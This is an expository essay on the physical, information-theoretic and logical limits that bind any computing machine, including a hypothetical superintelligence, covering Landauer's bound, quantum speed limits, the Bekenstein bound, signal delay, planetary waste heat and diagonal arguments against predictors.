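# Physical and uncertainty-based limits on what any thinking machine can achieve

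## What it means for a limit to bind every machine

Some limits on computing and prediction apply to every machine, whatever its design. The speed of light caps how fast one part of a computer can signal another, and no amount of calculation can reveal a truly random outcome in advance. The study of such limits draws on physics, information theory, computer science and statistics. AI companies are now planning for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. This makes it practically important to know how much these limits would hold such a system back on tasks that matter.

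Discussions of the limits on thinking machines often start with a passage from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyze all these data. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. He drew his evidence from astronomy, where the mathematician Alexis Clairaut had calculated that Halley's comet would pass closest to the sun around April 1759, and it returned close to that date. Laplace concluded that a molecule of air follows laws as strict as a planet's and that the only difference between the two is our ignorance.

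Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this state. But if all uncertainty is ignorance, enough intelligence should remove it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) count Laplace's picture among the reasons people assume that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power.

To predict the future, the intellect needs a world whose present state fixes its future, a complete list of the laws, an exact measurement of the present, and the capacity to do the calculations. Any of these may be missing. On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, the present fixes only the probabilities of some events. Every instrument has finite precision, and in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially, even a nearly exact measurement soon stops being good enough for prediction.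 The calculations require energy, time and memory.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out the exact reading even with perfect instruments. No particle has both a sharp position and a sharp momentum (its mass times its velocity), because the product of the two spreads never falls below about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds. For a five-gram coin whose position is sharp to a billionth of a metre, the minimum spread in speed is about 10⁻²³ metres per second, which makes no difference to how the coin lands. For an electron confined to the space of an atom, the minimum spread is hundreds of kilometres per second.

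### Every machine, or today's machines

Many of the limits people report in AI come from current designs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, mentions that today's models have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning. Engineers may fix any of these problems, but the speed of light will limit every machine they build.

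Three questions help to determine whether a limit binds every machine. Which law or theorem does the limit rest on? What does that law or theorem assume about the machine and the task? Would more thought, more data or another design remove the limit? A model's trouble with long inputs doesn't qualify, because no known law lies behind it. The delay of signals inside a computer does qualify. It follows from relativity and assumes only that the parts sit some distance apart. A designer can shorten the delay by packing the parts closer together but cannot eliminate it. In harder cases, the second question is usually the most important. For example, a theorem about the worst instances of a problem binds every machine on those instances but may have little bearing on the ones that come up in practice.

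Imagining an ideal reasoner, a mind with as much computing power and memory as physics allows, helps answer the third question. If even this mind would fail at a task, the obstacle lies in the world and greater intelligence will not remove it. Heninger and Johnson use a nearly identical concept, which they call a superintelligence. They define it as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is still subject to physical law, which is far stronger than the usual sense of the word. They point out that if this mind cannot do something, nothing less intelligent can either. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence well below an ideal reasoner, at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years.

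The ideal reasoner has a body of some sort, so its memory, computing speed and flow of data from outside are all finite. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) sets these three bounds on any agent that could physically exist. These bounds separate the ideal reasoner from AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly general agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes them all into account when planning. No computer can run it, though programs can approximate it.

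The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any reasoner could reach on it with given information, and headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for headroom to be small, and only the second shows a limit on intelligence. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or the ceiling itself may be low, as with calling a fair coin before the toss, where an ideal reasoner would be right 50 percent of the time, no more often than a child.

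### A coin, a loaded coin and a coin on film

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information you gain by learning which of two equally likely alternatives is true. Learning the result of a fair coin toss therefore gives you one bit.

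A loaded coin is worth less, since you could have half guessed the result. The average number of bits that you gain by learning an outcome is its entropy, and it doubles as a measure of how uncertain you were beforehand. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives the formula

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

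It equals 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when the result is certain. The table shows it for several versions of the coin.

| What the caller knows | Best possible rate of correct calls | Entropy of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 50% | 1 bit |
| The coin favours one side by 55 to 45, but not which side | 50% | 1 bit |
| The coin favours heads by 55 to 45 | 55% | 0.993 bits |
| The coin favours heads by 90 to 10 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
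| The coin's motion in the air, from a film good enough to compute the landing | close to 100% | close to 0 bits |

The example of a coin that favours an unknown side comes from Laplace. He supposed that a hidden defect raises the chance of one face from 1/2 to 11/20. A caller who does not know which face is favoured still has an even chance of being right on the first toss. But the chance of two heads in a row is slightly more than a quarter, because a head on the first toss is weak evidence that the coin favours heads. The exact figure is the average of (11/20)² and (9/20)², which is 101/400.

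Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one quantity by knowing another. It equals the first quantity's entropy minus the average entropy that remains once you know the second. Knowing which side the coin favours lowers the entropy of the next toss from 1 bit to 0.993, so the mutual information between the two is about 0.007 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so a single toss also gives only about 0.007 bits about which side the coin favours. More tosses give more information, and they can be used to estimate how often each side comes up. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many. After 400 tosses the typical error is 2.5 percentage points, half the size of Laplace's defect.

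Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced by more data or better reasoning. For Laplace's coin, it amounts to 0.007 bits. The other 0.993 bits remain however long the caller studies earlier tosses. If no data or reasoning available before the toss could remove them, they are irreducible uncertainty, also called "aleatoric" (from the Latin for dice). The first two rows of the table look identical, which shows that a probability alone does not reveal how much of each kind of uncertainty is present. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure as before a coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

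A coin in the air obeys ordinary mechanics, so its height, speed and spin largely determine which face comes up. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, use a coin toss to argue that the boundary between the two sorts of uncertainty depends on the available instruments: what looks like chance to one observer is missing knowledge to another with better equipment. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) has the same example with a die. This makes it hard to call a limit universal. The 50 percent ceiling binds every caller who must speak before the toss and knows nothing about how the thrower will move, but not a caller with a fast camera. A person who watched the camera's film at normal speed would probably still be guessing, so there is a lot of room to improve on human guessing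 here, and a better mind or a faster computer would help.

Anyone who states a ceiling must therefore also state what information the machine has. Statisticians do this when they define irreducible error as the error of the best possible predictor using a given set of inputs. If heads has probability p given those inputs, the best call is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two other sources of error. The type of model may be unable to express the best predictor, in which case another design helps. Training on a limited sample may also have missed the best predictor that the design could express, in which case more data helps. Extra inputs, such as the film, can lower the irreducible error itself, though the learner then has more to learn. Their scheme leaves out the time and energy that computing takes, and a real machine can also fall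 short because it runs out of either.

A limit on predicting an event applies to every machine only if it holds even for a machine with all the information that physics would let anyone gather beforehand. This is much harder to show than that the event can't be predicted from the data someone happens to have, and claims that an outcome is "inherently unpredictable" often don't meet this standard.

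### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues, who describe a future superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", sort the fundamental limits into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals, the energy needed to erase information, the speed of computing, the amount of information in a given space with given energy | Relativity, thermodynamics and quantum theory |
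| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies that no simulation reproduces precisely enough, and that run at the world's own pace | The lack of an adequate simulation |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that finite space or energy rules out, and the time and materials that building takes | Physical law and available resources |
| Ignorance and observability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement, which restrict both prediction and control | Missing data, and the limits of measurement |
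| Complexity | Problems that need more computing steps than any practical machine could take | Theorems and unproved conjectures, often about the worst case |
| Logic | Statements that a formal system can neither prove nor refute, and the lack of a general method for telling whether a program will ever stop | Proofs |

The six limits are not equally firm. Those from physics and logic hold up best under the three questions. A good enough simulation can replace a real-time experiment and shorten the wait, so part of that limit comes from today's tools. Missing knowledge is by definition uncertainty that more data can reduce, so ignorance binds every machine only where no measurement could supply the knowledge. On complexity, Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires. They do not settle which specific feats the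 six limits would rule out.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A derivation or proof has the widest reach because its conclusion applies to every machine that meets its assumptions, including machines nobody has built. If a coin is fair and callers have no information about the throw, no caller can expect to be right more than 50 percent of the time, so there is no need to test callers one by one. Whether a real coin and a real caller meet those assumptions has to be checked separately.

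A single camera rig that predicted 90 percent of coin tosses correctly would prove that the necessary information was available in its setting. A rig that failed would prove much less, since a better camera might succeed. Experiments can also confirm that a law holds under the conditions tested, but extending that result to all possible machines requires theory.

Field records, such as decades of weather forecasts or the results of forecasting contests, document what people and machines have achieved. A reliable success shows that the limit is at least that high, but failures are harder to interpret. If a thousand people predict coin tosses and average 50 percent, they may have reached a hard limit, or they may have lacked a useful tool, such as a camera to track the coin.

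A limit that binds every machine may not matter for a particular task. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it still makes money because its income depends on the average of many spins. To conclude from a limit on prediction that no machine can do a task, someone has to argue that the task depends on the prediction and that there is no way around it. Such arguments can be good, but they are only as strong as their weakest premise, which is usually about the task rather than the physics.

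## Limits derived from physical law: energy, speed, memory and distance

A computer's memory takes up space, its switches need energy and its signals take time to travel. Physicists have derived a numerical limit from each of these facts, but some limits are better established than others. In the table, E is the machine's energy above the lowest it could have, m is its mass, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it and T is the temperature of its surroundings. The constants are the speed of light c, Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), Planck's constant h (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and ħ, which is h divided by 2π.

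| Limit | What it caps | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound | Heat released per erased bit: at least kT ln 2 | Follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which physicists accept without a fully general proof |
| Margolus–Levitin theorem | Changes from one distinguishable state to another: at most 4E/h a second | Theorem of quantum mechanics, but reading "changes" as "operations" takes a further assumption |
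| Bremermann's limit | Bits processed: at most mc²/h a second | Conjecture with partial support |
| Bekenstein bound | Information held: at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | Proved in one version; the original form rests on black-hole physics |
| Speed of light | Distance a signal covers: at most 30 cm a nanosecond | Follows from relativity, with strong experimental support |

### The heat released by erasing a bit

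Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that destroying information releases a minimum amount of heat. Entropy, S = k ln W, measures the number W of microscopic arrangements a system might be in. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has twice as many possible arrangements as one that certainly holds 0, so resetting it to 0 lowers its entropy by k ln 2. But the basic laws of motion never merge two arrangements into one, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise to compensate, usually through the random motion of nearby molecules. To raise the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by k ln 2, the cell must give them at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

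The same result follows from a mechanical example, a single gas molecule in a box. A partition divides the box, and the bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. To reset the bit to 0 without checking where the molecule is, one removes the partition and pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves as heat.

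Someone who already knew that the molecule was on the right could have moved it across without using this energy. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, emphasizes this difference between erasing known and random data. Erasing a random bit moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings without creating any. When a computer erases a bit that it could have worked out from its other data, the surroundings gain the same entropy but the memory had none to lose, so the energy is wasted. Most erasures in ordinary computing are wasteful because each intermediate result follows from the input.

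The bound assumes surroundings at a steady temperature and a memory cell whose two states have equal energy and the same number of microscopic arrangements. Bennett adds that entropy need not leave as heat, since a machine could instead scramble the arrangement of something nearby. Refrigerating the computer saves no energy overall. A colder computer releases less heat per erasure, but pumping that heat out to warmer surroundings uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

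A power supply of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures a second at 300 kelvin under Landauer's bound. Today's chips release far more heat per operation than the bound requires, so engineers have a lot of room to improve them.

Philosophers of physics still argue about what the bound explains. Much of the dispute concerns Maxwell's demon, an imagined being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, apparently lowering the entropy of a gas without raising it anywhere else. On Bennett's account, the compensating entropy is produced when the demon erases its record of what it saw. John Earman and John Norton object that a demon subject to the second law needs no further explanation, and that nothing about information could save the law from a demon that is exempt. Bennett considers this the best of the objections and concedes that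 Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the compensating entropy to measurement instead. A machine that keeps gathering and erasing data performs both steps, so for such a machine the dispute is mostly about which step produces the entropy.

### Computing without erasing

Logical operations must release energy only if they lose information. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s, incorrectly, that every operation must release kT ln 2. A NOT gate loses no information because its output reveals its input, but an AND gate does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the input contains 2 bits of information and the output contains 0.81, so the gate discards 1.19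 bits.

In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can avoid such losses altogether. One suitable component is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. A machine built from these gates accumulates intermediate results that it would normally erase. Instead of erasing them, it can copy the final answer onto blank memory and then run the computation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value and leaves only the input and the answer. According to Bennett, the reversible version need not use much more time or memory than the original.

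Communication has no fixed minimum energy per bit. Engineers often quote kT ln 2 per transmitted bit, but Landauer (1996), in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication*, traced that figure to one special case, the usual kind of electromagnetic channel. He proposed other methods to show that the minimum can be avoided, though he did not offer them as practical designs.

In practice, a reversible computer would still need energy for several reasons, one of which is speed. In designs with warm surroundings, random jostling moves the parts both forwards and backwards through the computation, and only a driving force produces net progress. The heat released per step is proportional to that force and falls to zero only as the speed does. Two machines at half speed can therefore do the same work as one at full speed while releasing half the heat, but this requires twice the hardware. Idealised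 designs in which colliding billiard balls compute at constant speed release no heat, but they have to be perfectly shielded from outside disturbance.

Correcting errors also releases heat. A random bit flip adds randomness to the memory, and removing it is a form of erasure, so a machine that suffers ε random flips a second must release at least εkT ln 2 of heat a second. Bennett describes the thermodynamics of correcting errors in such machines as a subject in its infancy, and there is no general formula for the least energy a long and reliable computation must dissipate. A machine can also run out of memory. Running a calculation backwards clears the intermediate results but not the inputs, and a machine that continually takes in data from the world must store all of it, compress it, or release heat by erasing some.

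The Landauer bound limits how fast any machine can erase information at a given power and temperature. It limits how fast a machine can think only if the machine erases information as it thinks, as all of today's commercial computers do.

### How fast a state can change

The next limit, on speed, comes from quantum mechanics. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin asked how quickly a physical system can change into a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from the original. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 must make such a change.

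A quantum state is a combination of energy levels. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the energy Eₙ, with the lowest level set to zero, and let E be the average. Each component of the state turns like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ).

The two states are fully distinguishable when S(t) = 0. To find the earliest time at which this could happen, Margolus and Levitin use the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards. Put x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by pₙ and add over all the levels. The cosines add up to the real part of S and the sines to minus its imaginary part, which gives

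Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

If S is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so t ≥ h/4E.

A system can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. That rate applies to a system that alternates between two states. For a long sequence of different states, Margolus and Levitin find a maximum of 2E/h, or about 3 × 10³³ a second per joule. An older bound used the spread in energy, ΔE, instead of the average, so it allowed a system with modest average energy to change arbitrarily fast if its spread was large enough. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) compares the two bounds, which are equal when the spread equals the average.

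Nobody disputes the proof, which assumes an isolated system, but some people dispute whether a limit on distinguishable states is also a limit on operations. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer whose clock is a broad wave spread over many steps at once. The overall state changes so gradually that a computation of any length passes through only about three fully distinguishable states. The number of logic gates per second for each unit of energy therefore grows without limit as the computation gets longer. The machine must grow too, because its clock needs at least one quantum bit for every gate. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap the speed of computing, and that a cap also requires limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

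### Bremermann's older limit

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, had proposed a speed limit decades earlier in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He supposed that a machine represents information by energy levels and can use at most the energy of its whole mass, mc². He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting Δt cannot separate levels closer together than h/Δt. In that time the machine can then distinguish at most mc²Δt/h units of energy, each worth one bit. Dividing by Δt gives mc²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram and applied it to living things as well as machines.

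For one kilogram, the Margolus–Levitin rate of 4E/h is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Bremermann, however, counted bits sent through channels inside the machine, such as the link between memory and processor.

Bremermann called his limit a conjecture, and the step from uncertainty to bits in his derivation fails. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that quantum mechanics sets no minimum time for measuring an energy precisely. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990) report in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* that the limit drew heavy criticism but that other arguments have since justified a cap of the same form for communication.

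He also inferred that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties researchers were having with pattern recognition and theorem proving. An Earth-sized computer running for the age of the Earth could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits, whereas chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. He was right that no computer will ever play through all of chess, but a computer can play well without doing so. In 1997 one beat the world champion after examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

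### How much information fits in a given space

The limit on memory comes from black holes. Jacob Bekenstein, the physicist who proposed it in 1981, describes its origin in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*. Imagine lowering a box to the edge of a black hole and letting it fall in with as little energy as possible. The box takes its entropy S out of sight. A black hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to its surface area, and swallowing a box of energy E and radius R enlarges the area by at least 8πGER/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant. Multiplying by kc³/4ħG, the entropy per unit of area, gives an increase of 2πkER/ħc. If total entropy can never fall, the box cannot have held more than this:

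S ≤ 2πkER/ħc.

Dividing by k ln 2 turns the entropy into bits. G has dropped out, which suggests that the bound is not really about gravity.

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that the black hole's radiation would buoy up the box as it was lowered, which undermines the calculation. The definition of E is also a problem. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), a review, treats the bound as a conjecture and lists ways to violate it if E means only the energy of the fields inside the region. Quantum effects can make that energy negative, and the formula would then require a negative entropy. If E means the energy of the complete system, the system's boundary and radius become unclear.

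Horacio Casini avoided these problems by subtracting from a state's entropy and energy the amounts that empty space already has in the same region. His bound then follows because a standard measure of how well two states can be distinguished is never negative. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes this version as widely accepted and proven, but adds that it does not perfectly match Bekenstein's picture of information limited by size and energy. *The emergence of time* (2019) claims a rigorous derivation in a more general setting.

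In *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics*, Yurtsever (2019) argues from the second law for a related limit that does not depend on energy. A region can hold no more entropy than the largest black hole that would fit inside it. For a sphere of one litre, that is about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but the black hole would weigh as much as seven Earths. With one kilogram in the litre, the Bekenstein bound allows about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, and no one knows how to build a memory that reaches either limit.

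### One kilogram in one litre

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd combined these limits to work out the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He called it the "ultimate laptop".

For speed, he assumed that the machine's entire mass is available as energy, 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and applied the Margolus–Levitin theorem to get a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The number of processors sharing the energy doesn't change this total, because dividing the energy among a million gates makes each a million times slower.

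Lloyd estimated memory from the largest entropy that this much energy could have in a litre, rather than from the Bekenstein bound. Turning all the matter into radiation gives the greatest number of possible arrangements, and so the most entropy. The standard formula for the energy of radiation in a given volume gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin, nearly forty times that of the Sun's centre. The entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. This is about a hundred-billionth of what the Bekenstein bound permits. He counted only light, and including other particles would raise the figure slightly.

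He doesn't claim that anyone could build this laptop, whose memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors would be just as hard, because even at fewer than one error per ten billion operations, removing them through its surface would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold around 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, a rate limited by the strength of the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So even in this less extreme machine, almost all operations would have to be reversible.

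In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extends the calculation to everything close enough for light to have reached us since the Big Bang. He multiplies the density of matter by the volume to get the energy, converts that into operations per second and multiplies by the age of the universe. This gives about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits. Counting information that gravity might store would raise the number of bits to about 10¹²⁰, but that step depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet. The estimate ignores factors of ten or so.

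### Trying every key

These limits might make it infeasible to break encryption by trying every key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible values. A machine that tried them one at a time, erasing a single bit at each step, would need 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules at 300 kelvin. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for 2.7 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the present age of the universe. Running the machine at 3 kelvin, about as cold as deep space, would reduce the energy only by a factor of a hundred.

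The energy limit depends on the assumption that the machine erases a bit. Adding one to a counter is reversible, since subtracting one undoes it. Checking a key is also reversible if the machine then runs backwards to clear its intermediate results. An ideal reversible machine would therefore avoid the energy limit, but the speed limit would still apply. At one key per operation, the ultimate laptop would need nearly 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every key. A machine with the mass of the Earth and the same performance per kilogram would need 36 seconds, but it would be a fireball. A quantum search would reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root.

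Even the fireball could not try every value of a longer key. A 400-bit key has about 10¹²⁰ possible values, roughly the maximum number of operations that Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed since it began. So physics does put some searches beyond any machine, but only when there is no shortcut. An intruder could instead look for a flaw in the cipher or bribe someone who has the key.

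### Distance and the unity of a mind

Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. It would take about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, and a reply would take just as long. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower.

Whether a delay matters depends on how much a machine does in the meantime. Lloyd measures this by dividing the time a signal needs to cross a computer by the time one bit needs to flip. For his ultimate laptop the ratio is about 10¹⁰, so each part performs about ten billion steps before a signal from the opposite side can reach it. For a human brain the comparable ratio is about one, because a signal in a fast nerve fibre travels at around 100 metres a second and crosses the brain in a millisecond or two, about as long as a neuron takes to fire.

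A planet-wide computer running at a billion steps a second would complete 67 million steps in the time a signal took to reach the other side. Its parts would have to work on their own for long stretches and then exchange results, more like the offices of a company. It could not work as one mind the way a brain does, with each part responding to what all the others have just done. A machine running at that speed must fit within about 30 centimetres if every part is to keep up with every other at each step.

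Communication delay limits some kinds of thinking more than others. Distance barely slows work on a problem that splits into many independent pieces, such as testing a million drug designs. But when each step depends on the one before, adding computers on other continents does not speed up the work, and the whole chain is best run on one compact machine. Delay also means that distant parts of a system can act on different information before they have reconciled it.

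Signal delay puts a planet-sized machine at a disadvantage to a smaller one, but it doesn't make the machine slow by human standards. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, which is long enough for a signal at the speed of light to reach the far side of the Earth and return.

Packing the parts closer together shortens signal delays but makes the machine harder to cool, because computing produces heat throughout the machine's volume and that heat leaves through its surface. Doubling every dimension of a solid machine gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface.

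### Waste heat on a planet

A planet gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, this limit on cooling will hold AI back more than data or money in the coming decades. They claim that the Earth's ecology would collapse above a certain level of waste heat, but they do not calculate that level. They also assume that all computing gives off heat, which ignores reversible machines.

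The warming from a civilization's waste heat is easy to estimate without a collapse threshold. The Earth radiates about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, as a body at 255 kelvin would. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so warming by one degree increases it by about 4/255, or 1.6 percent. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, around a hundred times the world's present energy use. Releasing this much extra heat would warm the planet by about a degree, and by more once melting ice and additional water vapour amplified the effect.

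At 300 kelvin, 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts is enough for about 7 × 10³⁵ erasures a second. The Margolus–Levitin limit for a machine with the mass of the Earth is about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second, so heat would hold a conventional planet-sized computer some forty orders of magnitude below the quantum speed limit. Letting the planet become too hot to live on would close little of this gap. Radiated power rises as T⁴ and the energy needed per erasure rises as T, so the permitted rate of erasure rises as T³. An Earth radiating at 1,000 kelvin could support about 3 × 10³⁹ erasures a second, still 36 orders of magnitude below the quantum limit.

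Zhu and Zhu point out that solar and wind power mostly redirect heat the Earth would have received anyway, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. Waste heat from machines in orbit would bypass the Earth, but with no air or water to carry it off, it would have to be radiated away. An ideal surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt of waste heat needs roughly two square kilometres of radiator.

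Reversible computing would loosen the heat limit, but how much depends on how much energy error correction needs, which is still unknown. Even without reversible computing, the limit is far above what human thought requires. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a power budget of 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts could run about 10¹⁴ machines that each use as little power as a brain, or about 12,000 for every person alive.

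## Mathematical proofs about computing and learning

Physical law limits how much computing a machine can do. Mathematicians have also proved that some tasks are impossible even for a machine with unlimited time and memory. Several of these proofs work by building a problem out of the machine's own answers.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, there is a sequence on which it gets every digit wrong. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of what the program predicts from the digits before it, starting with its prediction for an empty string. For example, if the program always predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie, the sequence is 101010..., which a person could easily predict.

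Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses a diagonal argument to show that for every predictor a computer could run, there is a sequence that defeats it. He measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The defeating sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because generating it takes only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to flip each answer. Choosing at random does not help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit that the predictor is less likely to choose, which holds its success rate to about 50 percent.

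Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. This proof that the halting problem is unsolvable rules out only a method that works for every program, and it assumes unlimited memory. A computer with 400 bits of memory has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. A larger computer could in principle simulate it to find out which, but this might take 10¹²⁰ steps.

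In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions could act as a computer, with the digits of its position serving as memory. Whether the particle ever reaches a given region can then depend on whether a program stops. Someone who knew the exact starting position could still calculate where the particle would be at any particular time, but would have no general method for determining whether it would ever reach the region. Moore's proof requires a position with unlimited meaningful digits, but heat and quantum effects blur the position of any real particle, so the proof doesn't establish that the long-term behavior of any real object is undecidable.

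### How complex a good predictor must be

No predictor can learn every computable sequence, but for any n, some predictor can learn every sequence that has a program of n bits or fewer. Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, follows one whose output matches the data so far, and eventually stops making mistakes. It is slightly more than n bits long because it has to store a count of the programs that never stop producing digits.

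Every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must be about n bits long. Legg concludes that a powerful predictor cannot be simple, even with unlimited data and time. This is a mild restriction on a machine with a large memory, since even the ordinary kilogram of matter in Lloyd's calculations could hold a program of about 10²⁵ bits.

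The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor will eventually learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To predict the 101st digit, however, this predictor runs about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, which would take Lloyd's ultimate laptop nearly 400 years.

To use the diagonal argument against a predictor, a real opponent must work out what the predictor will output. That usually requires a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run it. Unlike the weather, a rival AI might have both.

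Legg also proves that no one can identify the most powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Above some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of axioms, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, even when it does. He therefore expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental. The theorem also applies to an AI that works from a fixed set of axioms.

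### Predictors inside the world they predict

A machine that predicts the world is also part of it, and *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that this alone rules out a perfect predictor. Wolpert describes any device that predicts, observes or remembers by its set-up and its final yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a fact if, for each yes-or-no question about the fact, some set-up guarantees the right answer.

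Every device has at least one fact that it cannot infer. For example, if a computer is asked whether its answer to this question will be "no", either answer is wrong. The same question can be rephrased as one about the distant future. In a deterministic world, the states in which the computer answers "yes" tonight lead to a certain set of states next year. Asking whether next year's world will lie outside that set is the same as asking whether tonight's answer will be "no".

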